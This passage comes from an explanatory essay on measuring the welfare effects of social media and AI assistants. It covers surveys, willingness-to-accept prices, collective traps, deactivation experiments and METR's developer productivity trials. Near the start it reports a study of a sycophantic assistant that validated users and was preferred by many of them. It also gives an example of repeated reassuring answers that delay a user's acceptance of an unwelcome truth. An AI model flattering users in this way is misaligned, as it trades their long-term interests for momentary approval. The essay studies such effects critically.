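If people now expect more from social interaction, their lower social ratings could mean that they enjoy their friends less than they did, which would be a loss of welfare, or that they enjoy them as much but use the rating scale more strictly. The unchanged amount of time they spend with others is consistent with both explanations. Researchers could test for stricter rating by asking participants to rate a described conversation between two invented friends. If people who had used the sycophantic AI gave that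 conversation lower ratings too, stricter rating would be a likely explanation.

The social result is also small, and the researchers classed the measure as exploratory. In the comparison version, a second model removed any remaining validation from the AI's replies, so ordinary assistants probably fall somewhere between the two versions. The study is still useful for choosing survey questions, because one version scored better on every question about the conversations and the other scored better on the question about people's social lives.

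Giving users a choice would not have solved the problem. In another experiment, 500 people had a short chat with each version, without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. Many of them seem to have known what they were choosing and to have wanted understanding more than advice.

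### Asking again later

Many consequences of advice appear only after the chat ends. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) therefore propose in *Position* that companies contact willing users days or weeks later and ask, for example, whether they regret what they did, see things more clearly or have made progress towards their goals. Anderson and colleagues want companies to use the answers first to evaluate assistants and then, if the answers prove valid, to train at least one optional mode for long-term well-being.

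One example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer on any one evening, but after several weeks of such answers, she may have put off accepting that the other person isn't interested. She could give every reply a thumbs-up, and only a later question would reveal that she wishes she had seen it sooner.

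Anderson and colleagues acknowledge the objection that follow-ups are sparse, biased and a risk to privacy. The bias can be large. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users regret following some advice. If a fifth of them answer the survey but only a tenth of the others do, the company gets 40 answers with regret and 80 without, so regret appears to affect a third of users instead of a fifth. The survey can still show which of two versions causes more regret, as long as people's willingness to answer doesn't depend on the version they used.

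Sparse survey answers are a bigger obstacle to training. If a user reports regret after exchanging 300 messages with an assistant, the developer has to work out which replies contributed to it. Anderson and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation, or scoring individual replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's perspective. Both methods again rely on a quick proxy, which someone would have to keep checking against real outcomes.

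Waiting also doesn't help if the question is too narrow. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, helpfulness ratings stayed stable while people grew sadder about stopping. The two users in the habit example could wait a year before answering and still correctly say that a week's use adds 2.

Questions about regret are broader, but people can regret only what they recognise as a mistake. A user who sends a cruel message can trace the damage to the assistant that drafted it, but one whose sleep has worsened slightly every month may blame his job. The Claude users who still believed in a conspiracy saw nothing to regret. A high rate of regret is therefore a good reason to investigate a product, but a low rate is weak evidence that it is harmless, especially if its effects are gradual.

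### Do adapted tastes change the answers?

Reflection can correct for temptation. A man who watches clips until midnight against his own plan will probably say the next day that he watched too many. Reflection corrects less well for adapted tastes. A woman who left her choir for a video feed and came to prefer it would sincerely answer in a survey that she spends her time well. Asking her a month later would not help, because her tastes would be the same.

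If asked to compare her life with the one she had before, she would judge both by her present tastes. The sycophantic AI may affect answers in a similar way. If three weeks of agreement make people value being understood more and being challenged less, they will rate an agreeable assistant more highly even after careful thought.

Adaptation affects some survey answers less than others. A company can ask a user how many hours she slept last night or how many evenings she spent with friends last week. She may misremember, but her answer doesn't depend on her opinion of video clips or on how strictly she rates her life. Someone still has to decide that sleep and friends matter, and a user might object that she happily traded some evenings with friends for restful ones at home.

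A company could let users set their own criteria by asking them at sign-up what they hope to gain and what they would hate to lose, then asking months later what had happened to each item. This would measure outcomes against tastes that the feed had no part in shaping, but some people will have dropped a goal for good reasons. If a user had written "keep singing", the follow-up would show that she had stopped and didn't mind, but not why she had lost interest.

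## What users would accept to give up access

Two users can feel the same about a product but rate it differently because they use the scale differently. Economists avoid this problem by asking how much money a user would need to give the product up, which is called her willingness to accept. If a user gets a feed for free and would need $40 to go without it for a month, economists conclude that she is $40 a month better off with it. The sum of these amounts over all users is the product's consumer surplus, the value people get from it beyond what they pay. However, the amounts also depend on how much money people have. A student might give up a feed for $20 when a surgeon who likes it just as much would want more.

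### Eliciting a price with real money

If a researcher simply asks people for their price, they may name a high one, as they would when selling a car. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a way round this in 1964:

1. The participant names the lowest payment she would take.
2. A computer draws an offer at random. Her answer has no effect on it.
3. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she gives up the product and receives the full offer. Otherwise she keeps the product and receives nothing.

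Suppose the least a user would accept to give up the product is $40. If she asks for $60 and the computer draws an offer of $50, she misses a deal that would have left her $10 better off. If she asks for $20 and it draws $30, she has to give up the product for $10 less than it is worth to her. She can't gain by naming any price other than $40. The researchers then have to enforce the deal, for instance by checking that her account stays inactive.

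### What generative AI is worth to its users

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) valued chat assistants by asking American users whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500, and answered yes or no. The researchers analysed 1,491 answers from July 2025 and 1,908 from March 2026.

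One yes or no doesn't reveal anyone's exact price, but the share of people who refuse each sum traces out a demand curve. The curve that Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted can be written as

share refusing $p = 1 / (1 + (p/m)^b)

Half of users refuse when p equals m, so m is the median price. The larger b is, the more sharply refusals fall as the offer rises past m. The mean price is the area under the curve between $0 and $500. Multiplying the mean by the number of users and by 12 gives the annual surplus, which for 2026 is

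$124.50 × 115.3 million × 12 = $172 billion

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean price for one month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median price for one month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| American users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Annual consumer surplus | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The paper also gives the 2025 median as $2.27. The 2026 surplus is about twelve times the estimated $14.2 billion that the main developers earned from consumers worldwide in 2025.

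The mean is far above the median because a minority of users ask for a great deal. For example, ten users with prices of $0, $1, $3, $5, $10, $13, $40, $173, $500 and $500 would have a mean of $124.50 and a median of $11.50, close to the real figures, and the two highest prices would make up 80% of the total. In the survey, 12% of respondents refused even $500, and the calculation leaves out anything they would want above that. If the two $500 users in the example actually wanted $1,000 each, the mean would rise to $224.50 and the median would stay the same. The $172 billion therefore depends heavily on the people whose prices the survey measured least well. If every user had the median price, the total would be about $16 billion.

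Respondents did not receive the sum they accepted, and nobody checked whether they stopped using AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that people may answer hypothetical offers differently from real ones. The direction of the error is hard to guess, because a person might refuse an imaginary $100 on principle, or accept an imaginary $10 because she forgot about work she needs AI for. The researchers argue that any such bias probably affects both surveys, so the change over time is more informative than the amounts in either survey. This is reasonable unless people started to take the question more seriously as AI became part of their work.

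The question also covers every AI tool, so $124.50 a month doesn't measure the value of any one company's assistant. A person who would need $100 to go without all of them might give up ChatGPT alone for $5, since she could switch to Claude or Gemini.

### A rising price in the habit example

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their study is not a full welfare analysis, partly because it leaves out effects such as "digital addiction" and the loss or gain of expertise. The habit example shows how much these omissions can matter. Suppose a researcher waits until both users' use has settled, then asks what they would accept to skip a week. If they think only about that week, the user with the good habit and the user with the bad one both ask for 2.

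Their prices also rise together. In the first week, before either has a habit, each would ask for 0.5 to give up access. Both prices then quadruple, although one user is becoming better off and the other worse off.

Someone who considered later weeks would answer differently, because a week off weakens the habit. Suppose both users return to their usual way of choosing afterwards, and we count every later week as much as the present one. The user with the good habit loses about 7.7 in total from the week off. The user with the bad habit loses 2 during the week but gains about 2.3 afterwards, so he would be better off taking the week off even without payment. Willingness to accept can distinguish the two users only if they take these later effects into account, and participants in the phone experiment mostly did not plan for their habits.

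The amount people want for giving up AI may therefore have risen because the assistants became more useful or because using them became a habit. The assistants did improve between the two surveys, which would raise the price even if no habit had formed. But how often people use AI was the strongest predictor of their price, and the median was $36.90 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent ones. A programmer may ask for more because the assistant now saves her a day's work, or because she has forgotten how to start a program without it.

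To find out how much past use adds to the price people ask to give up an assistant, researchers could give newcomers the same assistant at randomly assigned times, then ask them all for a price on the same day. If those who started earlier asked for more, their longer use would explain the difference. The higher price could reflect a useful skill or a harmful dependence. To tell which, researchers would also need to measure something besides the price, such as how much work a programmer finishes with the assistant and how well she codes when it is down. If she gets more done and her unaided work stays as good as before, the higher price probably reflects a benefit. If she gets no more done and her unaided work deteriorates, she is asking for more money to make up for a loss that the assistant created.

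### Facebook after a month without it

Researchers can also pay people to abstain and then ask for their price again. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) did this with American Facebook users in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. They asked users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, with real money at stake, and the median was $100. They then randomly chose some of the people who would accept less than $102, paid them to deactivate, and used the rest as a control group.

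Deactivating Facebook freed about an hour a day. People spent less time online overall and more time on other things, including watching TV alone and socialising with family and friends. They knew less about the news, and their political views became less polarised. Their reported well-being rose slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Several weeks after the payments ended, they were still using Facebook more than a fifth less than the control group.

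Allcott and colleagues asked people how much they would need to be paid to stay off Facebook for the next four weeks. Those who had just spent a month without it asked for up to 14% less than the control group. They conclude that the usual measures may overstate consumer surplus.

Whether the original prices were wrong depends on why they fell. People may have overestimated how much they would miss Facebook. If so, they based their first price on a false belief, as Norma did when she picked the wrong box, and the later price is better evidence. Or their habit may have weakened. In the habit example, four weeks off would cut the price of the next week from 2 to about 0.56, whether the habit was good or bad. Both prices would then be accurate, the first for a person with the habit and the second for a person who had largely lost it, and the fall would not show which state was better for her.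 Facebook may also have come to feel less like something they owned, which would lower the price because people generally demand more to give up a thing they have than they would pay to get it.

The improvement in well-being is a stronger reason to doubt the original prices, because people had demanded substantial payments to deactivate Facebook, yet doing so left them feeling slightly better on average. But people may use Facebook to follow the news or hear about a cousin's wedding without expecting it to cheer them up, and they could be willing to give up a little happiness for that information. Those who deactivated did end up knowing less about the news.

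The correction is also fairly small. Lowering a price of $100 by 14% still leaves $86, so if this were the only error, Facebook would be worth a great deal to its users, but there may be others. Participants may have stuck close to the number they gave a month earlier, and a month may be too short for a habit of several years to fade. The deactivation group also excluded the people with the highest prices, who could include both those who benefit most from Facebook and those who depend on it most.

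### When leaving alone is the wrong comparison

A woman who deactivates Facebook for a study has friends who are still on it. The price she asks covers whatever she would miss while they carry on without her. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, point out that this is a poor guide to whether she is glad that the product exists. For a person who uses a free platform, they distinguish

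individual surplus = welfare if she and others use it − welfare if only others use it

product market surplus = welfare if she and others use it − welfare if nobody uses it

A student's welfare might be $0 if nobody has the platform, −$10 if she and everyone else use it, and −$60 if she is the only one who doesn't. She would ask for $50 to leave by herself, but would pay $10 for the platform to disappear. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. The usual calculation doesn't detect it because it is based on the assumption that people who don't use a product are unaffected by those who do.

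In the summer of 2023, the team tested for such traps among American college students, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. They used the 1964 method to find each student's price, narrowing it down through a series of choices between two options. Students first said how much they would need to be paid to give up their own account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then answered the same question assuming that researchers had also offered to pay the other participating students at their university to leave. Finally, they chose between keeping things as they were and deactivating the accounts of all participating students, including their own, and said how much they would pay for the deactivation or need to be paid to accept it.

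| Average value of keeping the platform for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student would leave | $55 | $47 |
| Other students have also had an offer to leave | $39 | $37 |
| All participating students would leave together | −$24 | −$6 |

About 90% of users wanted to be paid to leave a platform on their own, yet 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid to have everyone, including themselves, removed from it. Non-users would have paid even more, an average of $65 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram. In *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), users who stay on a platform they would rather do without most often cite fear of missing out, a reason given by 76% of these users on Instagram and 40% on TikTok.

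The result is clearer for TikTok than for Instagram, where the median user still valued the platform's existence at $10. The students may also have taken the collective offer less seriously than the individual one, because it depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university. That never happened, though the Instagram group estimated the chance at 45% on average. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, so people who love these platforms are probably missing from the averages. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who declined said they would prefer a world without Instagram.

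Students could name a negative value only for the collective offer, which might have pushed its average down. But even when Bursztyn and colleagues assumed that everyone willing to quit on their own without payment valued their account at −$210, the average for quitting alone was $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram. They also ran the experiment with map apps, whose users have little reason to feel left out. Students valued these apps even when everyone would lose them, so general hostility to technology companies doesn't explain the results.

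Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok, although 60% would have paid to remove it from their university for a month. Users may find a month's break alongside their classmates more attractive than losing the app permanently. If so, the negative surplus for four weeks should not be extrapolated to TikTok as a whole.

Leaving together is also hard to organise. Students still wanted $39 or $37 to leave after others had received an offer, so many would be tempted to stay. Australia has banned under-16s from having social media accounts. A 2026 research summary from BFI, an economics institute at the University of Chicago, reports that roughly one in four 14- and 15-year-olds complied. About two-thirds would have to comply before young teenagers thought complying was worthwhile.

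### Why a collective trap is not adaptation

None of this requires anyone's tastes to change. Bursztyn and colleagues stress that even people who foresee everything and have perfect self-control can be caught in a trap. The student who would pay $10 to be rid of a platform wants the same thing before and after she joins, but more of her friends are on it. Her choice to stay correctly shows what she prefers among the options she has, which never include everyone leaving.

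The two problems need different tests. Asking users whether they would remove the platform for everyone reveals a trap, because trapped users will say yes, but it doesn't reveal adaptation, because a user who has come to love clips will want everyone to keep them. Spending a month off the platform while others stay on may weaken a habit, but it will do little for a student whose friends still make plans on Instagram. A product can have both problems, as when a teenager joins to keep up with her classmates and finds two years later that she would miss the feed even if they all left.

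### Could assistants create a trap?

Asking an assistant how to descale a kettle leaves nobody else worse off, so this kind of use is more like using a map app than using Instagram. A trap is more likely where people compete, as they do for grades, jobs and promotions.

*Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether parents would pay more for AI if more teenagers used it. Roughly 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom said how much they would pay for three months of a premium AI plan, worth $60, for their child's education if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their area used AI. The choices had real stakes because the researchers carried out each parent's choice for the scenario closest to actual use. Parents offered an extra $1.83 for every ten percentage points of use by others, and their offers rose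 by more than 60% between the lowest and highest scenarios. In separate experiments, hearing about more use by others did not improve parents' opinion of the AI, which suggests that they offered more because of social pressure, not because they had learned that the product was good.

The researchers also told some parents about a field experiment in which students who had practised with unrestricted AI later scored nearly 20% lower on a test without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on thinking skills, but they offered just as much for the subscription. They were, however, more likely to prefer a world in which no student could use AI, with 57% choosing it compared with 44% of parents who had heard only about benefits.

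This is good evidence that demand for an assistant can depend on how many others use it, and that people can buy one while wishing that nobody had it. It doesn't show a negative surplus, because the parents never put a price on removing AI for everyone and gave up nothing by saying they preferred a ban. Fear of falling behind was also not the most common reason parents gave. Chicago Booth's *Parents Worry About Their Kids Using AI* reports that 20% of parents who supported a ban but allowed their child to use AI mentioned this fear, while more than 70% of parents said that AI would help their child in the short run. That help could mean that the child learns more, or only that the child moves ahead of classmates.

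Workers may face similar pressure. In the Stanford surveys by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the median amount users would accept to give up access was $9.10 a month higher for people who used AI for their jobs than for other users with similar characteristics. If part of that difference is compensation for falling behind colleagues who still have AI, adding up individual amounts overstates the benefit, because the total includes a disadvantage that users create for one another. Researchers could check by asking members of a department what they would accept to lose their assistants for a month while their colleagues kept theirs, and what they would accept if the whole department lost them.

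## Experiments that withhold the product

A price, like a rating, depends on the user's judgement of what a product does for her. Researchers can avoid relying on that judgement by taking the product away from randomly chosen users and measuring how they fare without it. If a feed has been disrupting a user's sleep, he should sleep better without it, even if he never suspected the feed was the cause.

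### What removal measures

Suppose a deactivation experiment with 2,000 feed users finds that those assigned to stop for a month sleep 20 minutes longer a night than the rest. In groups this large, differences in age, health or work mostly cancel out, so leaving the feed probably caused the extra sleep. But the experiment measured the effect on volunteers who already had a habit and whose friends mostly stayed on the feed. The effect also depends on what they did with the free time.

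Tappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that the same chatbot can look harmful, neutral or beneficial depending on what it replaces. Tappin cites, for example, an experiment from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* in which people spent 15 minutes either talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Talking to GPT-3 and talking to a stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, while the other two activities did not reduce it. So a chatbot might help someone who would otherwise watch YouTube and make no difference to someone who would otherwise talk to a stranger. It might harm someone who would otherwise see a friend, but the experiment didn't test that.

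A poorly chosen comparison can also exaggerate a benefit. Tappin describes a trial that compared users of Therabot, a chatbot for treating mental health problems, with people on a waiting list. Therabot's users improved more, but being on a waiting list may make symptoms worse, perhaps because people know they are going without treatment. People who give up an assistant for a study also know they are going without it, which could exaggerate its benefit in the same way.

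Tappin concludes that to learn how chatbots affect people's lives, researchers should compare them with whatever people would otherwise have done. Removal experiments have an advantage here because participants choose their own replacement, but they choose it only for a short time. A man who loses his companion chatbot for two weeks may wait for it to come back, whereas if he lost it for good he might join a club. The available replacements also change as AI spreads. Tappin points out that the friend someone would once have called may now be busy with a chatbot.

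### The habit example without the product

The length of the experiment also matters. Suppose both users in the habit example have settled into using the product, so the user with the good habit has a welfare of 3 a week and the user with the bad habit has −1. Once both stop, a week's welfare is just gS, and the habit S halves every week. The running totals compare each user's welfare with what it would have been if they had kept using the product.

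| Week without the product | Welfare, good habit | Running total, good habit | Welfare, bad habit | Running total, bad habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −2.00 | −3.00 | −2.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −4.50 | −1.50 | −2.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −7.25 | −0.75 | −2.25 |
| 4 | 0.13 | −10.13 | −0.38 | −1.63 |
| 5 | 0.06 | −13.06 | −0.19 | −0.81 |
| 6 | 0.03 | −16.03 | −0.09 | +0.09 |

In the first week both users lose 2, so a one-week test would make the product look equally valuable to each. The user with the bad habit has given up something he enjoys but still sleeps as badly as before. In the third week he is better off than if he had kept using the product, at −0.75 instead of −1. He doesn't make up for the first two weeks until week six.

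In this example, a short test can make a harmful product look beneficial, but not the reverse. So if people are worse off after two weeks without a product, that is weak evidence in its favour, whereas an improvement is fairly strong evidence against it, unless people are just enjoying the novelty of a break.

Researchers can't use the example to decide how long a real test should last, because the weekly halving is invented. If the habit faded by a tenth each week instead, the user with the bad habit wouldn't feel any benefit until week 12, and his running total would stay negative until week 29.

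A follow-up after people get the product back can help with this problem. Suppose both users stop for two weeks and then return. Both are worse off during the break. In their second week back, they have the product again, but their habits are still weaker than before the break. The user with the bad habit is then 0.72 better off than if he had never stopped, and the user with the good habit is 1.53 worse off.

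### Two weeks without AI assistants

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 625 ChatGPT users in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. Because both groups took a break, their expectations should be more alike. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

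About 84% of participants said they used AI most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the control group. People who took the break also reported more support from others and more frequent in-person contact. In daily surveys they reported more social interactions, and the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks. But the break had no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological well-being, and people spent about as much time working as the control group did.

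Participants' comments suggest how a tool for practical tasks could affect loneliness. About 8% said they had turned to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as by asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Others said they had more free time or felt more present in conversations, though 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives. This is compatible with the experiment in which talking to GPT-3 made people less lonely, because the alternatives there included YouTube and sitting alone, while here some people replaced the assistant with other people's company.

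The break reduced loneliness more for people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but not for people who spent more time with AI each day. A company therefore could not have used daily use to identify the people its assistant was making lonelier. The link with account age fits the idea that a ChatGPT habit slowly displaces contact with other people. However, Zhao and colleagues could not randomly assign account age, and early adopters of ChatGPT may differ from later ones in other ways. Participants also estimated their own daily use, and all of them used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day.

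Only people who would accept $40 a week to stop using AI could take part. Of the 7,900 people the researchers screened, 1,250 met this and the other criteria. In the habit example, both users' prices rise as their habits build, so an offer of 1.5 would recruit either of them in their fourth week but neither once their use had settled. A fixed offer therefore tends to exclude the people who have adapted most, and the study can't show whether a break would have helped or hurt them.

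The control group also lost more people, with 74% completing the survey at the end of the break, compared with 86% of those assigned to two weeks without AI. Money may explain the difference, since people could earn $80 for the two weeks but only $5.71 for the single day. The control group's extra dropouts could account for the whole effect only if their loneliness fell by roughly 0.74 standard deviations more than that of the controls who stayed. That seems unlikely, but a much smaller difference could have made the result, which had a p-value of 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they adjusted for the unequal losses. About 19% of the people who finished the two-week condition broke the rules at least once, which probably made the measured effect smaller.

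Two weeks after the break, about 440 participants answered another survey. People who had spent two weeks without AI were still less lonely than the control group, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also felt more competent and more autonomous, although the groups had not clearly differed on either measure at the end of the break. This resembles the follow-up in the habit example, where the user with the bad habit benefits most once he has the product back.

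The evidence that their habit weakened is less clear. They reported using AI less than the control group did, but the ChatGPT records of the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference in use. People may have kept up the contacts they made during the break while using ChatGPT about as much as before. Nearly 30% of the original participants also didn't answer the follow-up, so the groups may have become less comparable.

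### Facebook and Instagram before an election

A much larger experiment, run with Meta before the 2020 American presidential election, found that leaving social media slightly improved people's mood (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, 2025; journal version 2026). Participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks, and the researchers combined the answers into an index.

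| | AI assistants | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 625 | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Break, treatment group | 14 days | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Break, control group | 1 day | 1 week | 1 week |
| Payment offered per week | $40 | $25 | $25 |
| Improvement in emotional state (standard deviations) | No significant effect | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Clearly larger effect for heavier users? | No (loneliness) | No (emotional state) | No (emotional state) |

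The social media effects are equivalent to about 4% of people saying that they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Instagram effect was no longer statistically significant after Allcott and colleagues adjusted for testing many outcomes. Exploratory analyses suggested that the Instagram effect was largest among women aged 18 to 24 (0.111) and that the Facebook effect was larger among people over 35.

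The ChatGPT study found no clear effect on mood, but Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed one of 0.06. The two social media experiments needed thousands of people to measure effects this small. The ChatGPT result therefore doesn't show that assistants harm people's mood less than Facebook does.

About a quarter of the social media participants let researchers track their phones in enough detail to show what replaced Facebook or Instagram. People who left Facebook used it 37 minutes a day less, but their total time on phone apps fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram used it 20 minutes a day less, with no clear fall in total app time. The experiment therefore mostly compared Facebook and Instagram with other apps, not with time offline. If TikTok and YouTube affected people's mood in the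 same way as Instagram, the experiment would have found little effect even if all three were harmful.

The control group's short break also affects the measured difference in welfare. Suppose the user with the bad habit stops for six weeks while an identical user stops for one week and then returns. In week six, the difference in their welfare is 0.74. It would have been 0.91 if the second user had never stopped, but his habit is still weaker from his week off.

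As with the ChatGPT study, the results may not apply to people who declined to take part. Meta showed the Facebook invitation to 10.6 million people, and fewer than 0.2% of them entered the main sample. Dropout was less of a problem, since people in the six-week groups were only about two percentage points more likely to finish than the controls.

Allcott and colleagues also estimated the effects from the same data without using the random assignment, by comparing heavier users with lighter ones and by following the same people over time. These estimates erred in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign, so longer studies without random assignment call for caution. *Living with AI Companions*, for instance, followed users of the chatbot app Character.AI for an average of 12 months, much longer than any of these experiments. People who stayed more involved with their chatbots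 spent less time with others in person, which accounted for most of the link between involvement and lower well-being. That fits Zhao and colleagues' results, but having few friends may also lead people to use chatbots more, and only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed the second survey.

### Timing work with and without AI

In the ChatGPT study, people spent about as much time working without AI as the control group did, but they may have got less done. Measuring how long a particular job takes is a more direct test, because a programmer's fondness for an assistant might affect how fast she thinks she works but does not change when she finishes.

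METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran such a test with the tools of early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, task by task, whether the developer could use AI. They defined its effect as

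S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The developers expected AI to shorten their task times by 24%, and outside experts predicted nearly 40%. Tasks instead took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. After the study, the developers still estimated that AI had shortened their times by 20%.

AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% figure is out of date. The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured still matters for welfare, because they had just done the work and were judging a simple fact about it. If asked how much money they would accept to give up AI, they might have wanted payment for time it wasn't saving them. Like Norma's choice of the wrong box, their mistake doesn't require any change in taste.

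The slowdown also doesn't show that AI made the developers worse off, since some may prefer to spend slightly longer on a task if it takes less effort. But those who used AI mainly to finish sooner weren't getting what they wanted.

### When people refuse to go without

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) reports that the original developers now took 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new ones 4% less. The ranges for both estimates, −38% to +9% and −15% to +9%, include no effect. METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers refused to work without AI.

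Some developers refused to join a METR study that barred them from using AI for half their tasks. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off, but after interviews and surveys it attributed the developers' reluctance mainly to their higher expectations of AI.

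Reluctance to work without AI therefore distorted the test. It's harder to tell whether the reluctance came from adaptation. A developer who correctly expects to lose 18 hours by working without AI has a good reason to refuse, even if his tastes haven't changed. But one participant compared working the old way to "trying to get across the city walking" after growing used to taking an Uber. The old way of working hasn't changed, but this participant may now dislike it more or be worse at it. METR's data can't distinguish these possibilities from a correct belief that AI saves time.

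If adaptation is part of the explanation, fewer people will agree to a test of a product's effects as they come to depend on it more, and those who still volunteer will be the ones who can most easily do without it. In METR's study, this selection probably made AI look less useful than it was, since the missing tasks were those on which developers expected it to save the most time. We can't assume the bias would run in the same direction in a study of welfare, because people may be as unwilling to give up a product that harms them as one that helps them.

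*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) uses the tasks that developers did submit to estimate how much the selection might matter. The average speed-up was 6%, but it was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Their expectations therefore had some connection with the real gains, and leaving out the most promising tasks would lower the average. The largest estimated speed-up for any one developer was 25%, though luck probably contributed to that result. The analysis can't show how much AI would have sped up the tasks that developers kept back.

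Adaptation can also push the result the other way, by making people worse at working without AI. Suppose a task used to take a developer 60 minutes by hand and now takes her 50 minutes with AI. If her skills are unchanged, the experiment will correctly show a saving of 17%. If she is so out of practice that the task would now take her 75 minutes by hand, the experiment will show a saving of 33%, although she still takes 50 minutes with AI. The 33% correctly measures what she would lose if her assistant stopped working today, but her gain since she worked without one is still 17%.

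In an analysis of engineers who use coding agents, the research group Epoch AI points out that without AI they would build less, or build something different. The time it would take to reproduce their work by hand therefore overstates the time they save. If an engineer uses AI to write ten small tools that she would never have written herself, her gain is what the tools are worth to her, not the weeks they would have taken to write by hand.

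### Tests that do not require giving anything up

METR is considering several other designs. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more developers to take part. Researchers could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and researchers would need more people to detect the same effect. If the study ran for months, developers without AI might also regain skills they had lost, so being out of practice would affect the comparison less.

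Another option is to give everyone AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and had eight hours of active work to make a piece of code run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of people with Opus 4.6. Nobody had to give up AI, so people who depend on it were less likely to refuse to take part. But the pilot only compares the two models, so it would miss any effect that both have on people's unaided skills.

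Researchers can also follow organisations as they adopt a product. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They compared changes in work at firms that had just adopted the tools with changes over the same period at firms that hadn't yet adopted them. Developers became more productive at coding, but the firms' software output rose by less, partly because colleagues needed longer to review code written with AI agents. A test of individual developers could miss this extra review time, because it falls on their colleagues. But the firms chose when to adopt, so those that adopted early may have been changing in other ways too.

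Companies could run much longer experiments with holdout groups, which are randomly chosen users who keep an older version of a product while everyone else gets a new one. In the earlier habit example, the new version was slightly more fun but built a worse habit. For people who have never used either version, welfare is higher with the new one in the first week (0.61 versus 0.50), but it is lower in the second week (0.67 versus 1.03) and stays lower. A company that compared them for only a few days would launch the wrong version. A holdout lasting several months could correct this if the company measured sleep, friendships or finished work, but engagement alone would still favor the new version.

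One advantage of holdout groups is that people in them needn't accept a payment or feel that they are giving something up. However, holdouts usually test a feature or a version, not the whole product. If a company withheld an entire app from some people, they might install a competitor's app, and their friends would still be using the original. People may also leave during a long experiment, and if a harmful version drives away more of its users, the people who remain will make it look better than it is.

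The most direct test of whether people are better off for having started using a product would give it to randomly chosen people who have never used it. Their tastes have not yet adapted to it, so reluctance to give it up can't affect who takes part. The test could also detect harms that a break can't undo. If a man has lost touch with his friends after three years on a feed, a month without it may not bring them back, and a deactivation experiment would then find no effect on his friendships. A first-adoption experiment could detect the loss if it ran for long enough. In its first weeks it would have the same weakness as a short deactivation experiment, because a habit that harms users later can make them better off at the start. A product that takes effort to learn could instead look worse early on than it really is.

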